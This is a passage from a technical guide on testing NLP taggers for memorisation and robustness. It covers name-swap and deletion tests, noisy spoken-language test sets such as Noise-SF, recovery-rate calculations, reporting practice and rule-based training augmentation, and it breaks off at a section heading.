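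On four test sets, unseen mentions even scored higher. These are averages over the three taggers:

| Test set | Seen F1 | Unseen F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, development part | 56.9 | 67.3 |
| CoNLL-2003, test part | 54.9 | 59.5 |
| MSM tweets | 33.6 | 52.2 |
| Ritter tweets | 41.9 | 42.6 |

Augenstein and colleagues suspect that regular contexts helped the taggers on CoNLL-2003, which has many cricket reports where unfamiliar players' names appear in similar phrases. They treat the MSM tweets as an outlier. A difference in entity types between the seen and unseen groups may explain part of that result. Of the 1,432 mentions in the MSM test set, 1,110 are people, whom the taggers found much more easily than places or organisations. The unseen group will therefore look easier if people make up more of it than of the seen group.

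Memorisation can also lower the score on seen mentions. A tagger that has memorised "France" as a location will fail where CoNLL-2003 labels it as an organisation because it refers to a sports team. Something similar happened with one set of online discussions, where most seen names had a different label in training. Taggers trained on that collection had an average F1 of about 1 out of 100 on the seen names.

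Taillé and colleagues avoid this conflict by counting a mention as seen only if it had the same type in training. With that definition, seen mentions scored higher than new ones in all their comparisons. But it also makes the seen group easier by leaving out the names that a memorising tagger is most likely to get wrong. A better approach is to compare mentions of one type at a time and score the names with conflicting types separately. If a tagger gives most of those names their training type even where the sentence rules it out, that is strong evidence of memorisation.

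### Swap the names, then the context

Seen and unseen mentions occur in different sentences, some harder than others, so a difference in accuracy between them may not be due to the names. A swap test avoids this problem by keeping the sentence and replacing the name with another of the same type. If a tagger finds "Beijing" but misses "Bari" in the same sentence, the name must have made the difference.

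Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, made such swaps throughout the OntoNotes test set. They matched each name to its entry in Wikidata, a public database, and used its class there to choose a replacement. Beijing is classed as a "big city", for example, so Bari could replace it. For people, they combined first, middle and last names at random. They replaced 93% of all mentions, and the share of distinct name words that also occurred in training fell from 68% to 31%.

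They then changed the context. In each sentence, the program hid up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs and had BERT suggest replacements. It took words that BERT ranked between 100th and 200th, which were meant to be unusual but still grammatical. The six taggers they tested included an LSTM, three ready-made toolkits (spaCy, Stanza and Flair), BERT, and RoBERTa, a later encoder of the BERT type. Their F1 scores were:

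| Tagger | Original | Names swapped | Context swapped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

RoBERTa lost 29 points when the names changed and 5 when the context changed. It labelled 62.6% of the replaced mentions correctly, gave 17.4% the wrong type, set the wrong boundaries for 9.3% and missed 10.8%. In one altered sentence that describes someone as "a host of Beijing Tiyu Guangbo", RoBERTa labelled the radio station as a person.

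Random replacements would probably have lowered the taggers' scores less, because *RockNER* kept only those Wikidata names that the tested taggers mislabelled when given the name alone. It also chose context swaps that lowered the LSTM tagger's score, which partly explains why that tagger's score fell the most. *RockNER* is therefore a severe test of whether taggers can use context when the name gives no help, but a poor estimate of how much unfamiliar names lower scores in everyday use.

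Lin, Gao and colleagues conclude that taggers memorise names instead of reasoning from context, because performance fell less under context swaps than under name swaps. The large drop under name swaps supports this, but the comparison adds little because the two changes differ in strength. The name swaps replaced whole mentions, while the context swaps changed about two words in an average sentence of 18 or 19 and left alone words such as "in" and "of", which often reveal a name's role. Very few mentions failed under both kinds of swap, however, so testing with both reveals errors that either alone would miss.

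A replacement can also have the right type and still not fit the sentence. In one *RockNER* example, the original sentence named a tower, but after the replacement the speaker works on "the 12th floor of Jim Henson Company Lot". *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) raises the same concern about swapping organisation names during training. Its results were consistent with some reliance on memorised names, but names that did not fit their sentences could also have contributed.

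A control can help separate these explanations. The tester replaces each name once with a random name from the training data and once with a random unfamiliar name of the same type. Any drop in performance with familiar names comes from the swapping, and the extra drop with unfamiliar ones is an estimate of how much the tagger depends on knowing the name. The separation is imperfect because a tagger can use its memory of a familiar name to label it correctly even in a sentence where the name does not fit.

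In slot filling, the tester can often swap two values within the same request. "From boston to denver" becomes "from denver to boston", which contains the same familiar names and is just as natural. The prepositions determine the correct labels, so "denver" is now the departure city. If the tagger still marks "boston" as the departure city, it has memorised the city's usual role.

Testers can also change the labels. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* replaced labels such as LOC and ORG with arbitrary symbols such as A and B to see whether large language models relied on memorised pairs of names and labels.

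### Delete information that a person would need

After a swap, a tagger can still work out the right answer. In a deletion test, the tester removes words that a person would need and measures how much of the score remains. If much of the score remains, the model must be getting answers from something other than those words.

The most detailed recent deletion study concerns natural language inference, a sentence classification task, so its results apply to taggers only by analogy. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). For the premise "A woman is selling fruit at a market", "A woman is working" is an entailment, "The woman owns the market" is neutral, and "Nobody is at the market" is a contradiction.

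Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for MNLI, a standard natural language inference dataset, and their habits left clues to the answers, known as annotation artefacts. Negation words, for example, are especially common in contradictions. A simple classifier that reads only the hypothesis gets 54.3% of MNLI right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. For a later dataset, ANLI, annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. This left fewer clues, and the same kind of classifier gets only 42% to 43% right.

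Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from both collections and tested eight large language models alongside fine-tuned encoders. They measured the share of above-chance performance that each model retained:

share retained = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (original score − chance)

RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI, for instance, fell from 87.8% to 72.8%. It had been 54.5 points above chance and was now 39.5 points above it, so it retained 72%. The shares retained without nouns were:

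| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (a larger version on ANLI) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering | 43% | 38% |

Every model that answered directly retained 36–72% on MNLI and only 14–29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models, which had the same training data, differed in size but gave similar results. Shuffling the words instead of deleting nouns produced the same contrast between the two datasets.

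Raw accuracy can mislead in such tests because damaged input pushes language models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%, and retained only 22% by raw accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before choosing the highest, which raised the figure to 49%. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 do not provide answer scores, so their figures lack this correction and may be too low.

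MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models could also have memorised its items during pretraining. The researchers checked this against a public collection of pretraining text and found that performance fell about as much on items whose premises appeared there as on the others. When nouns were removed, the OLMo and Qwen models lost less performance on items that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve, which points to reliance on artefacts. GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok did not show this pattern on MNLI, so memorisation remains possible for them.

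To rule it out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for most of them, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 without MNLI's best-known clues. The remaining 52 paired the first version of a Wikipedia sentence with the current one. Volunteers labelled all the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items whose labels agreed.

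Without nouns, all eight models retained more on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on those without clues (37–57%). The researchers then kept only nouns and verbs, which removed negations and other function words. All seven models tested this way retained less on the MNLI-style items (42–59%) than on the others (62–74%). The MNLI-style items thus lost their advantage when the words that carried the clues were removed, and no model could have memorised these items. This is strong evidence for shortcuts, but the exact percentages are uncertain because most items had only one annotator, none of the annotators was a native speaker of English, and the hypotheses without clues were longer.

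Grok 4.7 was the only model that retained nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because it comes from one reasoning model and 400 items per task. Grok also retained more on the new items when they were written in MNLI's style than when they had no clues (50% against 42%), which suggests that it can use the same shortcuts.

A model that retains much of its performance without part of its input is not necessarily using a shortcut. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical collection, five models retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance when given no evidence. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the more common answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the models had most likely learned the biomedical facts. Similarly, a tagger may label "Paris" correctly without context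 because it has learned the name.

Removing nouns would often remove the mentions a tagger has to label, so a better deletion test would keep the mention and remove the words that determine its label. If "a ticket to boston" becomes "ticket boston", a reader can no longer tell whether Boston is the destination. A tagger that still confidently gives it one role may have memorised that role. But that role may also be the most likely one given the remaining words, so the tester should compare the result with the swap of "boston" and "denver", where the prepositions still show each city's role.

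Retained performance also needs a suitable baseline, because F1 over spans has no obvious chance level. On CoNLL-2003, the word-only BERT tagger of Agarwal and colleagues retained 87% of the full tagger's performance with zero as the baseline, but only 51% with their lookup table's score as the baseline. They trained the word-only tagger separately, so both figures show how well a tagger can do using only the names, not how much the full tagger relies on them.

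Deleting one side of the context at a time can show where the useful words are. In one set of LSTM taggers that could not see the word being tagged, the one that read only the preceding words scored 50.8, the one that read only the following words scored 56.6, and the one that read both sides scored higher than either.

### Too stable and too unstable

These results may seem to contradict the example of the four seats. The inference models kept too many of their answers after losing essential words, whereas the slot-filling tagger lost the right answer after a harmless rewording. A shortcut can cause both errors, because the model's answer depends on whether the cue is present and not on the meaning. The earlier rule that a number before "people" is a party size can fail in both ways:

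| | Party size still stated | No party size stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue present** | "a table for 4 people": correct, so the shortcut stays hidden | "4 people recommended this hotel": wrongly marks a party size, so too stable |
| **Cue absent** | "seats for 4": misses the party size, so too unstable | "leave after 4": correctly marks no party size |

A test reveals the shortcut only if it includes cases where the cue appears without the meaning, or the meaning without the cue. A test made only of harmless rewordings would miss the false party size in "4 people recommended this hotel", and a deletion test alone would miss the failure on "seats for 4". One model can have both weaknesses, as *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports for automatic essay scorers.

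Some recent language models do better on both counts, at least outside tagging. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), o4-mini scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for stability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at least 0.91, when the wording, format or quality of the input changed but its meaning did not. Models also scored 0.92 to 0.95 when a question lacked necessary information and the right response was to decline. But GPT-4o-mini's score fell to 0.68 when the input included interfering context.

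### Search for shortcuts automatically

A tester needs some idea of what to swap or delete. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for candidates in text classification. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the hypothesis containing a negation word. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method runs these programs on the training data and keeps the patterns whose association with a label holds up in two separate parts of the data.

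A causal check then tests whether a trained classifier uses the pattern. GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern but should preserve the meaning. The pattern's program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. The method then compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit, and counts a clear average drop as reliance. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

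On MNLI, the search reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns, of which BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Removing an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 8 points.

The pattern that failed the test for both models pairs a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest association of all, multiplying the odds of a contradiction by ten. Because it failed, Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as a correlation that the models do not exploit. However, removing it caused an average drop of 7.4 points, more than removing either of two patterns that BERT did rely on by their test. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so it may have failed because there were too few examples.

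On film reviews, the method found strong associations between praise words and positive labels but no reliance on any pattern it tested. The researchers expected this because sentiment words are central to the task. The edits could also explain the result, since removing "excellent" while keeping a review positive generally means adding different praise. The classifier may therefore rely heavily on praise without depending on the particular words removed.

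The method would need several changes to work for tagging. Words in one sentence have different labels, so a pattern would have to describe a position, such as a number directly before "people". The edit would have to preserve the value and record its new position. The method could then compare the probability that the tagger gives the party-size label to the 4 in "4 people" and to the 4 in "seats for 4". The statistical tests would also have to allow for several mentions in the same sentence, since these are not independent examples.

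It would be harder to decide which of the confirmed cues are shortcuts. A negation word does not by itself make one sentence contradict another, so heavy reliance on it in MNLI is clearly suspect. In slot filling, many strong cues are legitimate, such as "to" before a city, and a good tagger should become less certain when they disappear. The tester would therefore need requests whose correct label is clear without the cue, such as "boston is where i want to go", and a person would have to check that it is clear.

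## How to build a spoken-language test set and measure the loss

Swapping and deleting words can identify the cues a tagger relies on, but not how often relying on them will cause errors when people phrase requests in their own way. To measure this, a tester rewords each labelled request as a user might and compares the tagger's F1 on the original and reworded versions. Many published figures for slot filling come from one family of test sets, which began with RADDLE, a benchmark for dialogue systems.

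### Choose the kinds of variation

Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *RADDLE*, used five kinds of variation in wording and speech. Liu and colleagues later turned the altered requests into a slot-filling test set called Noise-SF, in which a request for a museum appears in all five forms:

| Kind | Usual cause | "i am looking for a museum to visit" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | slips and improvised abbreviations | i 'm loking for a musem to visit |
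| Speech errors | a speech recogniser mishears | i am looking four a museum two visit it |
| Paraphrase | the user chooses other words | can you recommend a nice museum nearby |
| Wordiness | the user says more than necessary | i really enjoy visiting museums where ever i go … |
| Simplification | the user clips the request | please recommend a museum |

These five do not cover the way people hesitate and correct themselves when speaking aloud. To include this, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, added filled pauses, repeated words, false starts and corrections to written requests. A BERT model scored 85.98 on the altered requests, and 91.05 when they left out corrections such as "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge", which contain two plausible values but only one that the speaker wants.

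*On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) started from variation seen in Amazon's live traffic, including capitals, punctuation and abbreviations. Its BERT tagger's slot F1 on ATIS, a standard set of flight requests, fell from 94.5 to 22.7 when the whole request was in capitals. The training requests were mostly in lower case, so converting the input to lower case would recover most of this loss without retraining. A tester should read the system's own logs before choosing which variations to test, because typing errors, for example, matter little to a system that only takes speech.

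### Obtain the sentences

Logs are less useful as a source of test sentences. Liu and colleagues considered using real noisy requests for Noise-SF but found that they could rarely infer the clean version. Without it there is no pair to compare, so the test set has to be built by altering clean requests.

Peng and colleagues built their test set from MultiWOZ, a large collection of written conversations about trains, hotels, restaurants and tourist attractions. They hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and required an approval rate of at least 90% on past work. Each worker saw a user's request with the conversation before it and wrote a paraphrase, a wordy version, a short version and a version with typing errors. Peng and colleagues told the workers to repeat the slot values exactly, which makes labelling easier. Real users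 have no such instructions, so the test may understate how much values vary. Some workers ignored the rule, for example by changing "cheap" to "inexpensive".

Peng and colleagues generated the speech errors automatically. They had a program read the requests aloud, added background noise and ran a speech recogniser on the audio. They aimed for a word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken) of 30%. This is a harsh setting, since they note that recognisers usually stay below 10% in quiet rooms, and a recent Whisper recogniser had an error rate of 13.69% in *Spoken Function Calling* (2026). In that study, the main obstacle to understanding requests was misheard names and numbers, which are the words a slot-filling tagger has to find.

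Testing several noise levels is more informative than testing one. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) used a synthetic voice to read 120 requests, added white noise at four strengths, transcribed the audio with Whisper and grouped the transcripts by word error rate. A developer can then look up the loss at their own recogniser's error rate. But a synthetic voice speaks more evenly than most users, so some recordings of real people are still necessary.

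### Carry the labels over and check them

For Noise-SF, five graduate students labelled the altered requests by hand. The test set has 14 slot types and 861 clean requests, each with five altered versions, though an appendix gives 800 requests per kind. The labels were 98% accurate in a manual check.

Noise-SF has 56,119 training requests and 5,000 validation requests, all of them clean. RADDLE deliberately allowed only 50 training examples per domain, so a poor score there could reflect too little training data, but that explanation is much less likely for Noise-SF. If the training set included altered requests, with misspellings such as "musem", a tagger could pass the test by memorising common misspellings.

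Some alterations require the annotators to decide how to label the new text. "12:00" keeps its single label as "twelve", but "13:45" may become "thirteen forty five", which needs three labels. When "4 star" merges into "4star", the label covers the unit as well as the value. In "looking four a museum two visit it", the recogniser has added two numbers that should have no label, so the sentence also tests for false alarms.

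If the user said only "for 4", without a cue word such as "people" or "seats", the label would depend on the previous turn of the conversation. Annotators therefore need a rule on whether to label what the speaker meant or what a reader can work out from the words. Labelling what the speaker meant measures the recogniser and the tagger together, while labelling from the words measures the tagger alone. Labelling a sample both ways would show how often the labels differ.

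Programs can transfer labels with less manual work. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues searched the recogniser's output for strings similar to the original values and converted spelled-out numbers back to digits. If a value was too distorted to find, they dropped its label. Annotators who checked 1,000 sentences of each kind judged between 96.7% and 99.2% of the annotations correct. However, dropping labels makes the test easier, because a tagger is then not penalised for missing the most badly garbled values. Speech recognition had changed 40.8% of the values in their data, so dropping labels may have raised the scores noticeably.

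Sengupta and colleagues avoided the transfer problem for most of their noise types by having trained staff change only the words around the values. They left out requests that the staff couldn't plausibly change, and they required at least 95% of a checked sample to be realistic. The resulting test sets differed in size. For example, only 99 of the 893 ATIS requests had an abbreviated version. They therefore compared each noisy set with the clean versions of the same requests, because comparing it with the full test set would have mixed the effect of the noise with differences in difficulty.

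Alterations made by a program need to be checked for meaning as well as labels. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a library of 68 alterations, each with a fixed name and definition. Tran had a language model judge whether 313 altered texts kept their original meaning. Layout changes always passed, but changes to words, such as typing errors, synonyms and dropped words, passed only 74% of the time. The judge may have been too strict in some cases.

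### What untreated taggers lose

Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM tagger and a second tagger that adds BERT representations, neither with any protection against noise. They also counted how many mentions and how many context words each kind of variation changed.

| Test set | Mentions changed | Context words changed | LSTM F1 | BERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| Typing errors | 38.5% | 62.6% | 64.3 (−31.5) | 67.6 (−28.6) |
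| Speech errors | 27.9% | 17.4% | 82.1 (−13.7) | 82.8 (−13.4) |
| Paraphrase | 19.7% | 52.6% | 88.1 (−7.7) | 90.4 (−5.8) |
| Wordiness | 17.8% | 39.9% | 82.2 (−13.6) | 84.4 (−11.8) |
| Simplification | 21.3% | 67.0% | 85.9 (−9.9) | 87.7 (−8.5) |

BERT reduced the average drop only from 15.3 to 13.6 points. RADDLE's own results, for a different task, also show the smallest drop from paraphrasing and the largest from typing errors. Its best dialogue model correctly tracked everything the user wanted in 53.2% of ordinary turns, 40.3% of paraphrased turns and 22.7% of turns with typing errors.

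Liu and colleagues conclude that typing errors mainly damage mentions, while paraphrase, wordiness and simplification mainly damage the context. Their counts fit the second claim but fit the first less well, because typing errors changed an even larger share of the context words than of the mentions. Only speech errors changed more of the mentions.

By a rough calculation, a tagger that found every unchanged mention, missed every changed one and made no false alarms would have an F1 of 83.8 on speech errors, 89.1 on paraphrase and 88.1 on simplification. The LSTM scored only one to two points below these figures, so changed mentions could account for most of its losses there. The same hypothetical tagger would score 76.2 on typing errors and 90.2 on wordiness, which is 12 and 8 points above the LSTM. Wordy requests contain many extra words that a tagger can mislabel, and the count of changed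 words excludes additions. Misspelled context probably also causes the LSTM to miss some correctly spelled values. The match for the other three kinds could be a coincidence, since a real tagger finds some changed mentions and misses some unchanged ones.

The measured loss from typing errors also depends on how heavily the workers misspelled. One request in Noise-SF reads "yus i wod lik a tiket for onee", and few people type that badly. Sengupta and colleagues considered deliberate misspelling an unnatural task, so they replaced 15% of the words with real misspellings from public collections. Their BERT tagger lost 9.1 points on ATIS and 5.1 on SNIPS, a set of voice commands for tasks such as playing music. The datasets differ, but the 28.6-point loss on Noise-SF is probably well above what ordinary typing would cause.

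### Memorisation or lost information

Some altered requests no longer contain the information the tagger needs, so a drop in F1 does not prove that it has memorised names or phrases. A recogniser in Liu, Takanobu and colleagues' pipeline turned "for 3 people" into "free people". *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example in which "Heat down" became "Feet down". A careful reader might guess what the speaker wanted, but a tagger that fails on such requests has not necessarily taken a shortcut. A model that takes audio directly would still have the original sound.

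Short commands are especially vulnerable because they give any listener few other words from which to recover the meaning, so a simplified request can be harder to understand than a full one. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* (2026), a measure of misinterpretation after audio processing averaged 0.419 for commands about lists and 0.315 for general questions. The study concerns the overall intent of a request, not its slots, but the same reasoning applies to slots.

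Human scores on the altered requests can provide a more realistic ceiling than the tagger's clean score. The tester asks annotators to label the altered requests without seeing the originals, and scores their answers in the same way as the tagger's. Suppose the annotators reach an F1 of 90 on the speech errors, where the LSTM scored 82.1. Of the 13.7 points the LSTM lost, about 5.8 would then be due to missing information and the other 7.9 to the tagger itself.

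Those failures may come from the mention or the context, and the tester can find out which by undoing half of each alteration. For the misspelled museum request, one version corrects only the mention ("i 'm loking for a museum to visit") and the other corrects only the context ("i am looking for a musem to visit"). If the tagger succeeds on the first and fails on the second, it depends on the spelling of the mention. If it fails on the first, the unfamiliar context is enough to cause an error.

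Sengupta and colleagues' human-written sets are already of the first type, since the values stayed intact. Slot F1 on ATIS fell from 94.5 on clean requests to 89.8 on paraphrases and 78.0 on abbreviations. These losses must come from the context, which is good evidence that the tagger depends on familiar wording. A swap test would still be needed to find out which words it depends on.

### The recovery rate

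Once a developer has tried a repair, the next step is to measure how much of the loss it removed. Dong and colleagues define the recovery rate as

recovery rate = (repaired F1 on noisy data − original F1 on noisy data) / (original F1 on clean data − original F1 on noisy data).

If a repair raises the LSTM's F1 on speech errors from 82.1 to 85.0, it recovers 2.9 of the 13.7 lost points, a rate of 21%. The rate is zero if the noisy score doesn't change, 100% if it reaches the original clean score, and negative if it falls.

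The clean score in the formula must be that of the original tagger. Liu and colleagues' written definition instead uses each tagger's drop from its own clean score, although their published rates follow the formula above. One of their repairs lowered the clean score on SNIPS from 93.9 to 76.3 and raised the score on typing errors from 55.7 to 62.8. It recovered 18.6% of the loss by the formula, but would have recovered 65% by the written definition, mostly because its clean score fell.

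Dividing by the original loss also magnifies small differences when that loss is small. Dong et al. and Liu et al. tested similar LSTM taggers on data from the same source, yet their untreated scores differ by 0.6 points on each of the four kinds of variation they share. Because the difference is so consistent, it probably comes from the set-up rather than chance. It equals a recovery rate of 2% on typing errors but 8% on paraphrase, so a reported recovery of 5% on paraphrase means very little.

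Averages of recovery rates inherit this problem. For one repair on Noise-SF, Liu and colleagues report these results:

| Kind | Points lost | Points recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 31.5 | 12.0 | 38.1% |
| Speech errors | 13.7 | 2.0 | 14.6% |
| Paraphrase | 7.7 | −0.3 | −3.9% |
| Wordiness | 13.6 | 1.0 | 7.4% |
| Simplification | 9.9 | 2.2 | 22.2% |

The reported 15.7% is the average of the five recovery rates, but the repair recovered 16.9 of the 76.4 lost points, or 22%. The first figure gives every kind of noise the same weight, and the second gives more weight to kinds that cause large losses. Neither is wrong, but typing errors alone account for 71% of the recovered points, so both figures would be misleading for a voice assistant.

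Liu and colleagues switch to the second method for their single-noise results on SNIPS. Simulated recognition noise lowered the untreated tagger's score by only 3.6 points there, and one repair lowered the score by a further 19.9 points, giving a recovery rate of −553%. The published average for that repair is −52%, but averaging the individual rates, as they did for Noise-SF, would have given −164%.

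The averages being compared also have to cover the same kinds of noise. In Dong and colleagues' BERT results, the untreated tagger averages 86.3 over four kinds of noise and the repaired one 88.1, a gain of 1.8 points. The untreated tagger's overall score is 82.6, which would make the gain 5.5 points, but that score seems to include typing errors, which the repaired tagger's 88.1 leaves out.

### Program-made and combined noise

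Writing thousands of altered requests by hand is expensive, so many studies use a program. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offers 20 general alterations and 60 for particular tasks. One inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces a letter at random ("Ireland" becomes "Irland"), another uses common misspellings ("definitely" becomes "difinately"), and a third misspells only names. Others substitute synonyms or append irrelevant text. The toolkit can apply several alterations in a row, and it scores the results for fluency and similarity to the original so testers can discard sentences no person would write.

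A program can repeat the same alteration exactly, vary its strength and record where each value ends up, but users' errors don't follow its rules. Simulated recognition noise lowered the LSTM's score by only 3.6 points on SNIPS, whereas the output of a real recogniser lowered it by 13.7 on Noise-SF. The two datasets differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Liu, Takanobu and colleagues ran a more direct check by having people speak 240 requests, based on 120 sets of intents and values from the test data, and transcribing them with an older recogniser, DeepSpeech2. Their BERT model's F1, which covers intents as well as slots, was 93.40 on the original test set, averaged 86.95 over four kinds of simulated noise, and fell to 65.22 on the spoken requests. A quarter of the model's errors on the spoken requests involved more than one kind of difficulty, which tests of one noise type at a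 time would miss. Another 29% had nothing to do with noise or unusual wording, so not all of the drop can be attributed to a lack of robustness.

To test combinations, Liu and colleagues applied TextFlint to SNIPS. The untreated LSTM scored 93.9 on the clean requests and as follows on the altered ones:

| Noise | F1 | F1 if each noise kept its own share |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 55.7 | – |
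| Synonyms | 80.8 | – |
| Irrelevant text | 71.2 | – |
| Typing errors and synonyms | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| Synonyms and irrelevant text | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Typing errors and irrelevant text | 38.5 | 42.2 |
| All three | 33.0 | 36.3 |

The last column estimates each pair's score from the single-noise scores. For example, synonyms alone leave 86% of the clean score, so adding them to typing errors should leave about 86% of 55.7, the score with typing errors alone. This rule predicts both pairs with synonyms to within a point. Typing errors and irrelevant text together lower the score more than the rule predicts, possibly because a tagger relies on context most when the value is misspelled, and irrelevant text makes that context harder to use. Irrelevant text alone lowered the score by 22.7 points without changing any mention, so that loss cannot come from damaged values.

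Names of noise types are not reliable across papers. On SNIPS, Liu and colleagues list an untreated score of 62.2 under spelling errors, and Dong and colleagues list the same score under homophones, words that sound alike. Several repairs' scores also match, so the two columns almost certainly come from the same test. A reader who took "homophones" literally would think a repair had worked on misheard words when it had only been tested on misspellings. Tran argues for fixed definitions because each study otherwise builds its own version of an alteration, which makes results hard to compare.

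### What to report

A sound report gives the clean F1 before and after any repair, and a separate F1 for each kind of noise, because the clean score doesn't show how well a model handles noise. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, but with typing errors it lost almost nine times as many points as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost only 1.3. The experimenters caution that they generated the errors with a single random seed, the number that determines which letters a program changes.

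An average can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Tran found that swapping easily confused words had almost no effect on language models' average accuracy on a set of science questions, although about fifty answers changed for each model, with about as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A report on a tagger should therefore give the number of mentions lost and the number gained after each alteration.

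Training the same tagger with different random seeds gives slightly different scores, so a report should give the spread as well as the average. Dong et al. and Liu et al. both averaged three runs but gave no spread, which makes their smaller differences hard to judge. If a program generates the noise, its seed should vary too.

The choice of test requests also adds random variation to the score. If each of the 861 requests in Noise-SF had one value, a recall of 82% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. A paired bootstrap accounts for this when comparing two taggers. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the test requests, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the taggers. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* uses this method to report a gap of 11.8 points with a 95% interval from 9.2 to 14.4.

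Very small test sets can produce odd results. *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used only 30 requests of each kind from RADDLE. In one setting, ChatGPT scored 68.2 on clean requests and 70.6 on the versions with speech errors, although the errors are unlikely to have made the task easier.

Finally, the test should include a kind of noise that no repair was designed for. Researchers have reused the RADDLE and SNIPS sets for several repairs, including *Noise-BERT* (2024), so developers now know which variations to expect. Success on one kind of noise may not carry over to another. When Liu, Takanobu and colleagues trained BERT on all four of their noise types, its score on speech recognition errors rose from 82.35 to 89.86. When they trained it on just the other three types, the score reached only 83.48.

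## Adding rule-based noise to the training data

The easiest way to repair a fragile tagger is to alter its training sentences with a simple program and train on both versions. This needs no new annotation, because the program derives the new labels from the old ones. It helps a good deal with misspellings and misrecognised characters, but much less with paraphrases and wordy requests.

### Six recipes and their labels

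The recipes below all alter the request "find a cheap hotel in new york", which has the labels O O B-price O O B-city I-city.

| Recipe | What the program does | Altered request | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | adds, deletes or replaces random letters | find a chep hotel in new yorrk | unchanged |
| Word deletion | drops random words | find cheap hotel in york | O B-price O O B-city |
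| Word insertion | adds words that a language model rates as likely at that point | find me a cheap little hotel in new york | O O O B-price O O O B-city I-city |
| Synonyms | replaces random words using a thesaurus | find a low cost hotel in new york | O O B-price I-price O O B-city I-city |
| Homophones | replaces random words with others that sound the same | find a cheep hotel inn new york | unchanged |
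| Mention swap | replaces a mention with another of the same type | find a moderately priced hotel in boston | O O B-price I-price O O B-city |

Liu and colleagues tested all of these except mention swaps on slot filling. They edited characters with probability 0.15 and changed words with probability 0.3. Homophone substitution is still used for speech. *MSMT-FN* (2025), a classifier for Mandarin marketing calls, replaces about one character in ten with a homophone so that it learns to use the surrounding words when the speech recogniser gets a character wrong.

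When a replacement has more words than the original, the extra words need labels. *An Analysis of Simple Data Augmentation for Named Entity Recognition* (2020) gives a rule for synonyms. If the replaced word had a B label, the first new word gets B and the rest get I. If it had an I label, all the new words get I.

Deletion also needs a rule. If "new" is deleted from "new york", "york" becomes the first word of the mention, so its label must change from I-city to B-city. Otherwise the I label follows an O, which is invalid. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) reports errors of this kind in about 30% of the inspected NER examples that a language model generated in Fongbe, a West African language. The generated data made NER worse but helped part-of-speech tagging, which does not depend on where a name starts and ends.

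Deleting words can remove the evidence for a label even when the label remains valid. If the program deletes "from" and "to" from "from boston to denver", Boston is still labelled as the departure city, but only the order of the cities and their names now support this. Training on many such copies could encourage the tagger to memorise each city's usual role. Insertion can instead make the labels wrong, because the language model may add a real value such as "expensive", which the program then labels O.

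### Noise-aware training

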